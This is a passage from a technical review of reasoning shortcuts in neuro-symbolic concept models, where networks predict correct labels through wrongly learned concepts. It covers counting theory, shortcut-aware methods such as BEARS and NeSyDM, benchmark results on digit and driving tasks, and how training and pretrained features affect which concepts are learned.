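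Two of their conditions are hard to meet in the driving example. The theorem requires correlations between learned variables to be below 1/14, but a red light usually means that no green light is on, so those two variables are probably more correlated than that. More seriously, the theorem assumes that some method has already separated the variables correctly. Training an extractor on driving labels doesn't guarantee this, and a shortcut that merges two concepts violates the assumption.

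### What a shortcut-aware model reports

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, propose a different aim. A shortcut-aware model should be confident about concepts that the training signal determines and uncertain about the others, without losing label accuracy or requiring costly annotations. Such a model is a mixture of the optimal maps that remain after every affordable remedy:

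p(c | g) = Σ_α ω_α · 1{α(g) = c}

Here g is the true combination, c is the learned one, and ω_α is the positive weight of map α, with all the weights adding up to 1. If all the maps send g to the same combination, the model gives that combination a probability of 1. If they send g to n different combinations, suitable weights can give each a probability of 1/n, which is the greatest possible uncertainty.

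Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with two maps for the driving example. Both recognise green lights, but one labels pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and the other labels both as "pedestrian". An even mixture of the two maps predicts green lights with certainty. When an image shows only a pedestrian or only a red light, the mixture gives each of those two concepts a probability of 0.5 but still predicts "stop" with certainty.

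With the first map alone, the autonomous ambulance would drive at a pedestrian in an emergency with full confidence. The mixture would lower the probability of "go" to 0.5, and an engineer could program the vehicle to brake whenever that probability is below 0.99. Braking at this threshold would prevent the accident, but the ambulance would also brake at every red light, because the mixture gives pedestrians and red lights the same output. The emergency rule would therefore remain useless until somebody resolves the ambiguity.

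The outcome is worse if no restriction has reduced the number of maps. An equal mixture of all 823,543 driving maps gives each of the seven "stop" combinations a probability of 1/7 on every image where the car must stop. Four of the seven contain a pedestrian, so the model assigns a probability of 4/7 to a pedestrian being present, even when the road is empty. A label classifier with a lookup table could produce the same output. That figure would match the true frequency of pedestrians only if they appeared in four out of seven such images. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues present awareness as a complement to the other remedies. This example supports them, because the fewer maps remain, the more informative a shortcut-aware model's output can be.

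### Why independent concepts prevent awareness

A predictor that assigns each concept a probability independently of the others cannot represent every mixture, as the earlier example with a green light and a pedestrian showed. Most neuro-symbolic predictors work this way because summing over combinations then takes much less computation.

XOR with a shared per-object network has two optimal maps. For an image pair whose true bits are 1 and 0, one map gives (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1), so a shortcut-aware model should assign each output a probability of 0.5. Each bit is then 1 with probability 0.5. An extractor that stores only these two per-bit probabilities has to multiply them, which gives 0.25 to each of (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Half of the probability falls on (0, 0) and (1, 1), which have the wrong label. Training penalises this and moves the extractor towards certainty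 in either (1, 0) or (0, 1).

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, observed the result in 20 training runs. All 20 networks learned to predict the XOR label, and 11 of them did so with the bits flipped.

They also proved how general the problem is, assuming that each image determines its concepts and each combination of concept values determines its label. They call the set of readings that the remaining maps give a true combination its confusion set. An independent extractor can mix all the maps only if, in every confusion set, some concepts have fixed values, the others take every possible combination of values, and all the resulting combinations lead to the correct label. This is because an independent extractor that allows two values for each of several concepts must also allow every combination of those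 values.

The condition for representing every choice of weights is stricter. Each confusion set must contain either one combination or two that differ in a single concept. A rule that sets the label equal to the first concept and ignores the second meets this condition. The extractor can then be certain about the first concept and undecided about the second. However, van Krieken and colleagues regard such rules as meaningless in practice.

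The driving example fails the condition when the extractor is unrestricted, because its "stop" combinations form a confusion set of seven and a set of the required form always has 1, 2, 4 or 8 members. Independence does more harm on some images than on others, though. When no green light is on, the car stops whatever the other two concepts are, so an independent extractor can be undecided about both and still predict correctly that the car stops.

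Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) questioned whether independence causes trouble in typical tasks. In their main example, each of two digits is 0 or 1, and the label indicates whether at least one is 0. Independent extractors learned the right digits, but a more expressive model did not. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts when the same network reads each digit separately. Only a pair of 1s has the label "no", so the network must read 1s correctly. It then cannot read 0s as 1s, because a pair of 0s would get the wrong label.

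Their own comparison covers both tasks and partly supports each side. It measures calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The joint network reads both images at once and has one output per combination. The sequential network predicts the second digit after fixing the first. Each network uses either the ordinary label objective or a uniform target, which trains it to give equal probability to all combinations that fit the label.

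| Network and objective | Concept accuracy, task without shortcuts | Calibration error, task without shortcuts | Calibration error, XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, ordinary | 99.9% | 0.2 points | 55.0 points |
| Joint, ordinary | 69.3% | 29.7 points | 45.0 points |
| Joint, uniform target | 75.7% | 0.8 points | 6.6 points |
| Sequential, ordinary | 99.9% | 0.1 points | 55.0 points |
| Sequential, uniform target | 88.8% | 15.0 points | 10.2 points |

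A network that can represent the right mixture may not learn it. With the ordinary objective, the sequential network was as overconfident on XOR as the independent one. The uniform target corrected most of this overconfidence, but it also pushes the network toward uncertainty where the data would have determined the concepts, and the sequential network lost 11 points of concept accuracy on the task without shortcuts.

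### BEARS: an ensemble trained to disagree

BEARS obtains a mixture by training several extractors and averaging their outputs. Each extractor can predict its concepts independently, because the concepts can still be dependent in the average. If one XOR network predicts (1, 0) for a pair and another predicts (0, 1), their average assigns probability 0.5 to each of these and zero to (0, 0) and (1, 1), which would give the wrong label.

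Members trained in the usual way might all learn the same map. BEARS therefore trains them one after another, and member t maximises

log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t(C | x) ‖ p̄_t(C | x)) + γ₂ · H(p_t(C | x))

The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards a concept distribution far from p̄_t, the average over the members so far, including the new one. The third rewards uncertainty within the new member. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need careful tuning. If they are too small, the members converge on one shortcut. If they are too large, the members differ but fit the labels badly.

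In theory, an ensemble might need as many members as there are optimal maps to reach the greatest possible uncertainty. Marconato and colleagues used five for the digit tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA. On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced the calibration error of the concepts from 69 to 37 points for DeepProbLog, from 71 to 38 for the semantic loss and from 70 to 36 for Logic Tensor Networks. An ordinary ensemble of DeepProbLog models, without the term for disagreement about concepts, reduced the error only to 64. For pairs of digits absent from training, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error from 87 to 38 points for concepts and from 92 to 39 for labels, so the model's confidence in a label was also a better indicator of whether the label was likely to be wrong.

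On BDD-OIA, the error averaged over all concepts fell from 84 to 58 points. The improvement was greater within groups of related concepts, such as those for driving on or stopping, where the error fell from 75 to 14.

These are large improvements, but an error of 37 points still gives little reason to trust any particular confidence value. The ensemble was also too uncertain about the digit 1 on MNIST-Half. It showed high uncertainty about every digit except 0, but the sum 0 + 1 = 1 also determines how a network reads a 1 if it reads digits separately. An appendix to the paper lists both 0 and 1 as unaffected by shortcuts.

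Training time per batch grows with the number of members. On MNIST-Half with DeepProbLog, a training batch took 0.073 seconds for the fifth member, compared with 0.011 seconds for a single ordinary model.

### NeSyDM: filling in concepts step by step

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, or NeSyDM, need only one network, which starts with every concept masked and fills in the values over several steps. It predicts the concepts independently within a step, which keeps the computation manageable, but each step uses the values already filled in. For the XOR pair, it can choose 1 or 0 for the first bit with equal probability and then choose the opposite value for the second. Half of its samples would then be (1, 0) and half (0, 1), all with the correct label.

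Since nobody has annotated the true concepts, training first draws a likely combination of concept values that fits the label. It then masks some of the values and rewards the network for restoring them. A second part of the objective rewards predicting the correct label, and a third rewards variety among the combinations. To predict a label, the model draws many combinations, applies the rules to each and takes the most frequent result.

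| Calibration error of the concepts | DeepProbLog | BEARS with DeepProbLog | NeSyDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | 69.4 points | 36.8 points | 4.6 points |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 81.0 points | 28.8 points | 2.6 points |
| BDD-OIA | 38.9 points | 16.0 points | 18.9 points |

NeSyDM is far better calibrated than BEARS on the digit tasks and slightly worse on real driving scenes. The two papers report very different driving errors for plain DeepProbLog (84 and 39 points), so their figures can be compared only within each paper. NeSyDM's digit results depend on how training encourages variety. The version in the table rewards variety only among combinations that fit the label. A version that rewards variety among all combinations had an error of 37.9 points on MNIST-Half, no better than BEARS.

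Concept accuracy on MNIST-Half also rose, from 43% to 71%. A developer cannot count on the same gain in another task, because the labels do not favour the correct map over the shortcuts.

NeSyDM's main computational advantage is that it scales to problems too large for an exact sum over combinations. In one test, the network had to assign one of five levels of travel difficulty to each of the 900 cells of a map so that a standard algorithm would find the easiest route. It found the right route in 97% of cases, compared with 81% for the best competitor that also predicted discrete levels. But the method needs either rules that compile into a compact circuit or labels that divide into separately checkable parts. Van Krieken and colleagues also found that the relative weights of the three training terms were critical to performance.

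### Averaging over symmetries

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, derive the mixture directly from the rules. They consider every reversible relabelling of the concepts that leaves all labels unchanged. Applying two of these in a row, or undoing one, gives another, so they form a symmetry group. The combinations that these relabellings can turn into one another form an orbit, and each orbit is a confusion set. The uniform distribution is the only one on an orbit that no relabelling alters, which makes it the natural report of ignorance.

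A developer can impose it on any trained model by averaging its output over the group G:

p̄(c | x) = (1/|G|) · Σ_g p(g⁻¹c | x)

In this formula, g is a relabelling and g⁻¹ is its reverse. The XOR group has two members, one that changes nothing and one that flips both bits. If a model gives (1, 0) a probability of 0.98 and (0, 1) a probability of 0.02, the average gives each 0.5. Averaging doesn't change the label probabilities, because every relabelling exchanges only combinations with the same label.

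Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf tested this on single digits from 0 to 5, with one label for 0, another for 1 and 2, and a third for 3, 4 and 5. Only 0 is identifiable.

| Method | Models | Training epochs | Label accuracy | Calibration error on the ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 58.8 points |
| Averaging over the group | 1 | 4 | 99.6% | 1.3 points |
| Uniform target | 1 | 4 | 99.5% | 5.4 points |
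| NeSyDM | 1 | 4 | 99.3% | 4.9 points |
| NeSyDM | 1 | 40 | 99.7% | 2.1 points |
| BEARS | 5 | 20 | 99.7% | 10.2 points |

The comparison favours averaging, which receives the correct group in advance, while BEARS and NeSyDM use the rules only to compute labels. The scoring also counts a tie among three digits as one-third correct, so a uniform answer's confidence matches its accuracy by construction.

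Calibration error can be misleading here. On an XOR task, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf averaged ten ordinary networks, most of which had flipped the bits. The average gave the wrong reading slightly more probability, and its calibration error was 59 points. Another ten networks happened to split evenly between the two readings, and their average had an error of 0.5 points, although the two averages were almost equally uncertain. An independent extractor with the uniform target had a low error of 1.6 points because it gave every bit a probability of 0.5, but its label accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

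Label accuracy also reveals a wrongly chosen group. Wrongly adding 0 to the group with 1 and 2 lowered calibration error on the ambiguous digits slightly, to 0.9 points, but reduced label accuracy to 84%. A group that is too small doesn't reduce label accuracy, but it corrects only some of the overconfidence.

A deeper limit is that the group contains only reversible relabellings. On MNIST-Half, both shortcuts available to a shared per-object network merge two digits, which cannot be undone, so the group of digit relabellings contains only the identity and averaging over it would not reduce the overconfidence. A larger group that swaps whole pairs would spread probability over all pairs with the same sum, including (0, 1) and (1, 0), even though the data distinguish these two for this network.

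### Choosing what to annotate

Uncertainty about concepts can also show which images would benefit most from a small number of annotations. Marconato and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog on a version of the Kandinsky task, in which the model must decide whether three images of coloured shapes follow a common pattern. They first annotated ten red squares, because the model could not learn the task without them. In each later round, they annotated the shape and colour of the ten objects the model was most uncertain about.

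When objects were chosen for annotation using uncertainty from BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 further annotations. With DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, it levelled off at about 75%, the same as with objects chosen at random. An overconfident model's uncertainty does not help locate its mistakes. Because neither alternative reached 90%, the experiment does not show how many annotations BEARS saved at equal accuracy.

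The benefit depends on uncertainty that varies between images. The equal mixture of all driving maps has the same uncertainty for every "stop" image, so annotators could use it to find "stop" images but not to rank them against each other.

### What agreement can prove

Marconato and colleagues warn in their survey that concepts can be wrong even when an ensemble agrees on them. If a task has no shortcuts, all extractors that predict the labels perfectly must agree, but agreement does not imply that there are no shortcuts. Networks with the same architecture and data may all learn the same wrong map because it is the easiest to learn. For example, if every member classifies pedestrians as red lights, the ensemble will be certain of the wrong concept.

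BEARS addresses this by searching for disagreement instead of leaving it to chance. This makes agreement more informative. If the search reached every optimal map, agreement would show that the learned map is correct, because the correct map is always among the optimal ones. But an ensemble of five or 20 members cannot cover the possibilities in a task like BDD-OIA, and the weights that drive the search can be too small for it to find a second map.

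Disagreement is stronger evidence. If two extractors get every training label right but read the same image differently, they prove that the labels do not determine the image's concepts. This proof fails if the extractors get labels wrong. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf increased the pressure to disagree in BEARS, label accuracy fell to 68%, and disagreement between members with such low accuracy may reflect only poor training. A developer who needs proof that a concept is safe has to get it from the rules and the data, for instance with the solver that searches for alternative maps.

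## Whether trained networks learn shortcuts, and whether the remedies stop them

Counting optimal maps shows which wrong solutions training could reach. Every theorem so far is consistent with training finding the intended concepts anyway, in which case shortcuts would pose no practical problem. Only experiments can show which solutions training finds in practice, and most have used small networks and synthetic images.

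### Training on every combination

The most direct test is the first experiment in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks on three-bit parity and on the digit sum, with every combination of concepts in the training data. To exclude failed training, they kept only runs with a label likelihood of at least 0.95, and trained new networks until each design had 30 such runs. They then counted how many had learned wrong concepts.

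| Share of near-optimal runs with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, all bits read jointly | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, one shared network per bit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digit sum, both images read jointly | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Digit sum, one shared network per digit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The figure of 82.9% cannot come from exactly 30 runs. It matches 29 out of 35.)

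In the parity task, the inputs were the three bits themselves, so a network could have solved it by copying its input. No jointly reading network did this, and these networks tended to give the same output to every combination with the same label, which is the label-classifier trick described earlier.

The zeros follow from the theory, because a shared network has only one optimal map for either task. In the parity runs, the same small linear layer read each of the three bits. The zeros confirm the count of optimal maps but don't show whether training favors some optimal maps over others.

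The digit-sum results also give the optimists some support. Choosing at random among a joint network's optimal maps would almost never pick the correct one, yet one DeepProbLog run in 30 and about one semantic-loss run in six avoided a shortcut. Training must therefore favour the correct digits to some degree, perhaps because a convolutional network applies the same filters to both halves of the image. This bias is much too weak for a developer to rely on.

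### Training with combinations missing

The next experiments used a shared per-digit network throughout and trained it on MNIST-EvenOdd, which has only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs of digits (the eight sums described earlier, in both orders). Even a shared network has 36 optimal maps here. Marconato and colleagues tried reconstruction, entropy maximisation and annotations of every 4 and 9, alone and together, with ten runs for each.

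| Concept F1 on MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Entropy | 0.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |
| Annotations | 0.1% | 21.5% | 0.2% |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 0.2% | 0.1% | 38.1% |
| Reconstruction and annotations | 1.9% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Entropy and annotations | 88.0% | 41.5% | 98.6% |
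| All three | 96.2% | 47.2% | 98.5% |

No remedy was reliable on its own. Entropy with Logic Tensor Networks gave the best result of any single remedy, but it lowered label F1 from 98% to 82%. Combining entropy and annotations worked well for two of the designs, and adding reconstruction made DeepProbLog's results better and steadier. The semantic loss never got above 62%. Marconato and colleagues suspect the cause is the extra network this design uses to predict labels, which can get the sums right even when the predicted digits do not add up to them.

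The annotations rule out every map except the correct one, yet they failed when used alone, partly because of how Marconato and colleagues tuned the models. They chose the settings primarily for label accuracy on validation data, which for Logic Tensor Networks gave the annotations a weight of only 0.01. A developer with few concept labels to validate against would probably tune a model the same way, and could switch off the remedy without noticing.

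The first row of the table suggests that training is more likely to reach some optimal maps than others. Any wrong reading of the even digits that fits the sums gets all five wrong, and the same is true of the odd digits. Of the 36 optimal maps, one therefore gets all ten digits right, ten get half right and 25 get none right. Picking maps at random would give an average digit accuracy of 17%. Logic Tensor Networks averaged 0.3%, with nearly perfect label accuracy. If each of the ten runs had reached an optimal map at random, the probability of all ten landing among the 25 worst would be less than 3%.

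The learned maps suggest a reason. In the runs with the best labels, both DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three different digits to represent all ten. Only two of the 36 maps use so few digits, and none uses fewer. In one of them, the network reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3, reads 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5, and reads 4 and 9 as 7. The three sums in the dataset then become 3 + 3 = 6, 5 + 5 or 3 + 7 = 10, and 5 + 7 = 12. Merging digits was apparently easier to learn than telling them apart, and the labels did not penalize it.

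Adding a second task helped much more than the annotations did. MNIST-AddMul contains only the pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). With sums alone, concept F1 was 0% in all three designs, although DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also had a label F1 of only about 68%, so they had partly failed to learn the sums themselves. With products alone, concept F1 ranged from 38% to 78%, and even the two better designs never read a 2 correctly, because the products do not determine its value. Training on sums and products together raised concept F1 to at least 98% in every design. As explained earlier, only the correct map fits both labels for these pairs, and training found it without further help.

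### Real driving scenes

On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog, because it guarantees that the predicted actions obey the traffic rules. The scores are averages over the four actions and the 21 concepts.

| Training on BDD-OIA | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Labels and entropy | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| Labels and concept annotations | 68.2% | 60.5% |
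| Labels, annotations and entropy | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| Extractor trained on annotations only | 64.8% | 60.3% |

Annotations raised concept F1 by 21 points and lowered label F1 by three. An extractor trained only on the annotations (last row) reached 60% concept F1, which is a realistic ceiling. About 40 of the points missing in the first row therefore reflect hard images, weak features or bad annotations, and only the other 21 reflect the lack of concept supervision.

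Without annotations, the model merged many combinations of concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same concepts for every true combination in the training images that leads to that action. A shortcut would look like this, but the runs do not meet the strict definition because the model also got many actions wrong (its label F1 was 71%). Some of its concepts may be poor because it had not learned the task well. The numbers also depend heavily on the set-up. In the tests by Andolfi and Giunchiglia described earlier, DeepProbLog without annotations had a concept F1 of 0.08 on the same dataset, compared with 0.39 here.

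### A common benchmark and its reruns

Researchers had few datasets with known shortcuts until Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) released rsbench in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. It has eight tasks. Three involve arithmetic with handwritten digits, including MNIST-EvenOdd and a new task with systems of equations. Three involve logic: random formulas over images of 0s and 1s, the Kand-Logic patterns of coloured shapes, and three-dimensional scenes in which the label depends on whether two objects share both colour and shape. The last two are BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, a synthetic version of BDD-OIA with rendered traffic scenes. The SDD-OIA generator picks a label, then picks concepts that lead to it, and then draws the image, so a developer can decide which combinations of concepts appear.

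The suite also measures collapse, the extent to which a model merges concepts:

collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of different concept combinations that occur in the test data or in the model's output, and p is the number that the model outputs at least once. For MNIST-EvenOdd, m and p count single digits instead of combinations. The faulty extractor in the driving table at the start outputs only four of the eight combinations, so its collapse is 0.5.

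A low collapse is no evidence that the concepts are right. An extractor that swaps pedestrians with red lights still uses all eight combinations, so its collapse is 0, the same as a correct extractor's. The measure can also miss real merging, because a single stray prediction makes a combination count as used.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained each model ten times on three of the tasks, using only the labels for the two neuro-symbolic designs.

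| Task | Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Kand-Logic | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Kand-Logic | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| SDD-OIA | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

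A collapse of 0.70 on ten digits means that the model used three of them. Collapse varied by only 0.01 between runs, so Logic Tensor Networks used three digits in practically every run, as in the 2023 experiment, although this time they also got many of the sums wrong. Collapse can miss poorly learned concepts, since on Kand-Logic the same design used every combination and still had a concept F1 of only 0.35.

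Bortolotti and colleagues also ran the ambulance test on SDD-OIA, keeping the concepts and switching to the emergency rules. Label F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. The theory predicts this harm, but the test had no control model with fully annotated concepts. Such a model might also have lost some accuracy under the new rules, so we cannot know how much of the fall the wrong concepts caused.

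The suite also covers models that are not given rules. Concept bottleneck models, given a few annotations, had concept scores between 0.44 and 0.61. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the annotations covered only four of the ten digits, and a model that learned those four and little else would score roughly 0.44.

These results date from 2023 and 2024 and come from models that were small even then. Later work has reproduced the results on the tasks with missing combinations. In 2025, Andolfi and Giunchiglia reported a concept F1 of 0.04 for DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd and 0.25 on Kand-Logic, almost the same as in rsbench. Their results for entropy combined with annotations, given earlier, also follow the pattern of the 2023 experiment. In their view, reconstruction and entropy alone work only in limited settings and fail on tasks like those in rsbench. In their survey, revised in August 2026, Marconato and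 colleagues still describe finding an effective remedy that needs little annotation as an open problem.

### Which solution training reaches

Training does favour the intended concepts on some tasks. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained standard models on the digit arithmetic in rsbench, with ten runs per task. In 40,000 test cases, the models got the label right with wrong digits only 94 times. Xu calls each of these cases a shortcut, though a few misread images do not amount to a wrong concept map. All 94 were products equal to 0, where misreading the digit next to the 0 does not change the label. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 had the role of 0, the misreadings occurred next to 7 instead. Twelve other results also allowed a different reading of the digits, but no run learned one.

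Much of this pattern would appear even without a preference in training. Random misreadings at the models' own error rates would also go unnoticed mainly at the 0, about 6.2 times per run. The models averaged 9.4 and exceeded the random figure in all ten runs. Training presumably accounts for the difference because it does not correct misreadings that carry no penalty.

On other tasks, the intended concepts have no advantage. When two optimal maps mirror each other, which one a network learns looks close to random. In the XOR experiment by van Krieken and colleagues, 11 of 20 shared networks flipped the bits. When some maps merge concepts and others keep them apart, the MNIST-EvenOdd runs suggest that small networks tend to merge them.

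The optimiser matters too. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) studied a task in which a network must tell cats from birds in photographs. The photographs come in groups of four, labelled only with the number of cats in each group. If a group contains one cat, the network can still get the count right by calling the cat a bird and one of the birds a cat.

In their most realistic experiment, they trained each of 32 starting networks twice on the same 1,024 photographs in the same order, once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and once with Adam, the two most common optimisers. The networks trained with Adam satisfied all 256 counts in every run, and those trained with SGD did so in 28. In all 28 pairs where both succeeded, the two networks gave different answers, disagreeing on a median of 90 photographs. Their accuracy on new photographs differed by a median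 of 4.1 percentage points, but a developer could not have used the counts to choose between them, because both networks satisfied every count.

The networks misclassified individual photographs in ways that cancelled within a group. The counting theorem concerns a different kind of error, in which a network consistently swaps one concept for another. Swapping cats with birds, for example, would turn a count of one into three, so the labels rule it out. With unlimited fresh groups, the labels would also rule out the networks' errors, because those errors would not keep cancelling. Gao and Jiang's result therefore applies to limited data, where training can produce wrong concepts even though only one concept map fits the task.

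They also proved that a wrong choice can become permanent well before training ends. Their proof covers a simpler model with fixed image features and small, full-batch updates. It considers the total probability that the model gives to all sets of answers that satisfy every count:

1. To change its answer for one photograph, the model must pass through a point where it gives "cat" and "bird" a probability of 0.5 each.
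2. Whatever the answers for the other photographs are, at most one of these two can satisfy the count, because changing one answer changes the number of cats.
3. At that point, the sets of answers that satisfy the counts therefore have a total probability of at most 0.5.
4. With small enough steps, training never lowers this total. Once it exceeds 0.5, no answer can change again.

Gao and Jiang tested this on 96 runs with 24 photographs each. When a run passed the threshold, they continued it in three ways, each changing how a correction to one photograph affects the others. All 288 continuations kept every answer, including the mistakes that 93 of the 96 runs had made by then. The runs typically passed the threshold after about 65% of the updates they needed to fit the counts. Under these conditions, a change of optimiser after the threshold comes too late to repair the concepts, however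 long training continues.

Even when only the correct answers fit all the training data, a network may not learn them. In another experiment, Gao and Jiang arranged pairs of photographs so that only the correct answers satisfied all the counts. Each photograph appeared in one pair of the same kind, with a count of zero or two, and in eight mixed pairs, with a count of one. A mixed pair fits both the correct answers and the reversed ones, so it reinforces whichever the network is already closer to. When the mixed pairs had 90% of the weight in training, all 96 runs learned every photograph correctly. At 98%, 25 runs ended with all 256 photographs reversed, and further training did not change this. These are not shortcuts, because the reversed answers violate the count for every pair of the same kind, and a developer would notice the errors. The number of optimal maps describes only what can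 achieve the best possible score, which training may never reach.

### Pretrained features

A network pretrained on millions of images can probably tell a pedestrian from a red light before it is trained on any driving labels. This is the most plausible reason to expect current models to do better than the small networks of 2023, but the evidence on it is mixed.

Gao and Jiang's cat and bird networks started from ResNet-18, an image model pretrained on the ImageNet collection. Networks trained with SGD and Adam gave different answers on about 9% of the photographs. Two sets of answers drawn at random from those that satisfy the counts would differ on about 42%, so starting from a pretrained network narrowed the choice considerably, but it did not remove the problem. All 60 networks that satisfied the counts were less accurate on new photographs than a network trained from the same start on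 the true answers. Their accuracy was about one percentage point lower for each additional percentage point of mislabelled training photographs.

The BDD-OIA experiment also used pretrained features. They came from an object detector trained on two large datasets with human annotations of pedestrians, traffic lights and other things. Only the layers on top of the detector learned from the driving labels. Concept F1 was still 39%, compared with 60% with concept annotations and the same features. A good backbone makes the right concepts available, but the layers above it can merge them if the labels do not depend on the difference.

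Bortolotti and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions. On Kand-Logic, its label F1 was 0.99 and its concept F1 was 0.32. On SDD-OIA, it lost nine points under the ambulance rules, the smallest fall of any model, even though its concept F1 was the lowest at 0.43. These scores are hard to interpret because CLIP had no rule layer in this test, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate its concepts from its internal activations. They used TCAV, which fits a linear classifier for each concept, and they warn that it can misjudge concepts a model has learned.

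### What would settle the question

Most of these experiments report an average concept score, which does not separate failed training from genuine shortcuts or show which map a run has learned. None of them trains a current pretrained vision model under a layer of fixed rules, on exhaustive data without concept labels, and records the map it learns.

The simplified driving task would suit such an experiment. The SDD-OIA generator could render all eight combinations of green light, red light and pedestrian equally often, in many streets. Researchers would train several hundred networks on the "stop" and "go" labels alone, varying the starting weights, the optimiser and the backbone, with some networks trained from scratch for comparison. They would keep the runs that get every training label right, report how many they discarded, and record the eight-row table each remaining network learned.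 An extractor with full annotations would serve as the control. They would then test all the networks, including the control, on the ambulance rules.

The experiment should include a second task in which the optimal maps differ only in the names of the concepts, such as XOR with one shared network. That would distinguish a tendency to merge concepts from a tendency to misname them, which need different remedies. If 300 successful runs with one kind of network produced no shortcuts, the true rate for that kind would very probably be below 1%, and a developer could reasonably treat the 823,542 wrong maps as only of theoretical interest for that task. If even a tenth of the runs still merged pedestrians with red lights, better backbones would not be a substitute for annotating pedestrians.

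## Whether the argument extends to learned rules and large pretrained models

The proof that labels cannot determine the concepts assumes that the rules are given and correct. Many concept models learn their rules along with their concepts, and large pretrained models have no separate rule layer, so the argument does not obviously apply to either.

Concept bottleneck models usually learn a linear layer, which gives each concept a weight and adds up the results. Deep Symbolic Learning, a neuro-symbolic design, instead learns a truth table that gives a label for each combination of concept values. If nobody annotates the concepts, they have no names during training, so a person has to work out afterwards what each one means.

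### Correct concepts without names

Without names, "correct" needs a new definition. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, say that a model has the intended meaning if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

Here P reorders the concepts, ψ renames the values of each concept separately, β* is the true rules and β is the learned rules. Each learned concept must therefore match exactly one true concept, and the learned rules must undo the renaming before they apply the true rules. A model that meets both conditions correctly labels every combination of concept values, including those absent from training.

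In the driving example, an extractor may swap the pedestrian and red-light concepts and turn on its green-light concept when no green light is on, as long as the rules compensate. The three concepts can be ordered in 3! = 6 ways and reversed in 2³ = 8 ways, so 48 versions of the correct model have the intended meaning.

A joint reasoning shortcut is a model that reaches the best possible training score without having the intended meaning. This definition excludes some failures that count as ordinary shortcuts, where the rules are fixed. For example, a shared network that flips both bits in XOR has only renamed 0 and 1, so it is not a joint shortcut. Marconato and colleagues write in their survey that every ordinary shortcut is also a joint one, but this example is an exception.

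### The odd-or-even example

Suppose a model must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The training data contain every pair of digits except those with an even digit first and an odd digit second.

Bortolotti and colleagues describe a joint shortcut for this task. The extractor outputs 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and the rules subtract the second output from the first. The result is 0 for two odd or two even digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, so the model predicts every training label correctly. For an even digit followed by an odd one, the result is −1, which isn't a valid label.

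Both parts of this model are wrong, but a joint shortcut can also have only one faulty part. The extractor could read only the parity of each digit while the rules still add the two outputs and check whether the sum is odd. Or the extractor could read all ten digits correctly while the rules are wrong. The training data cover 75 of the 100 pairs, so a truth table that fits them can hold either label in each of the other 25 cells. That allows 2^25 tables, about 34 million, and only one is correct.

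A model that extracts concepts correctly can learn the wrong rule only if some combinations of concepts are missing from the training data. If every combination appears, the labels determine the rule's output for each one.

### How the count grows

The counting theorem carries over with one change. The sum now runs over pairs of an extractor map and a rule table:

number of joint shortcuts = Σ_(α,β) 1{β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data} − (number of pairs with the intended meaning)

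In the simplified driving task with exhaustive data and an unrestricted extractor, 40,611,200 pairs of concept maps and learned rules fit the labels, and 48 of those pairs have the intended meaning. When the rules are fixed, 823,543 concept maps fit the labels.

Much of this increase comes from table cells that are never used. An extractor that uses only two combinations reads only two cells of the table, so the other six can hold any value without affecting predictions. Ignoring unused cells leaves 6,588,344 pairs, eight times the number for fixed rules. Each is one of the 823,543 fixed-rule maps with some concepts reversed, so learning the rules adds no new kind of mistake to this task when the data are exhaustive.

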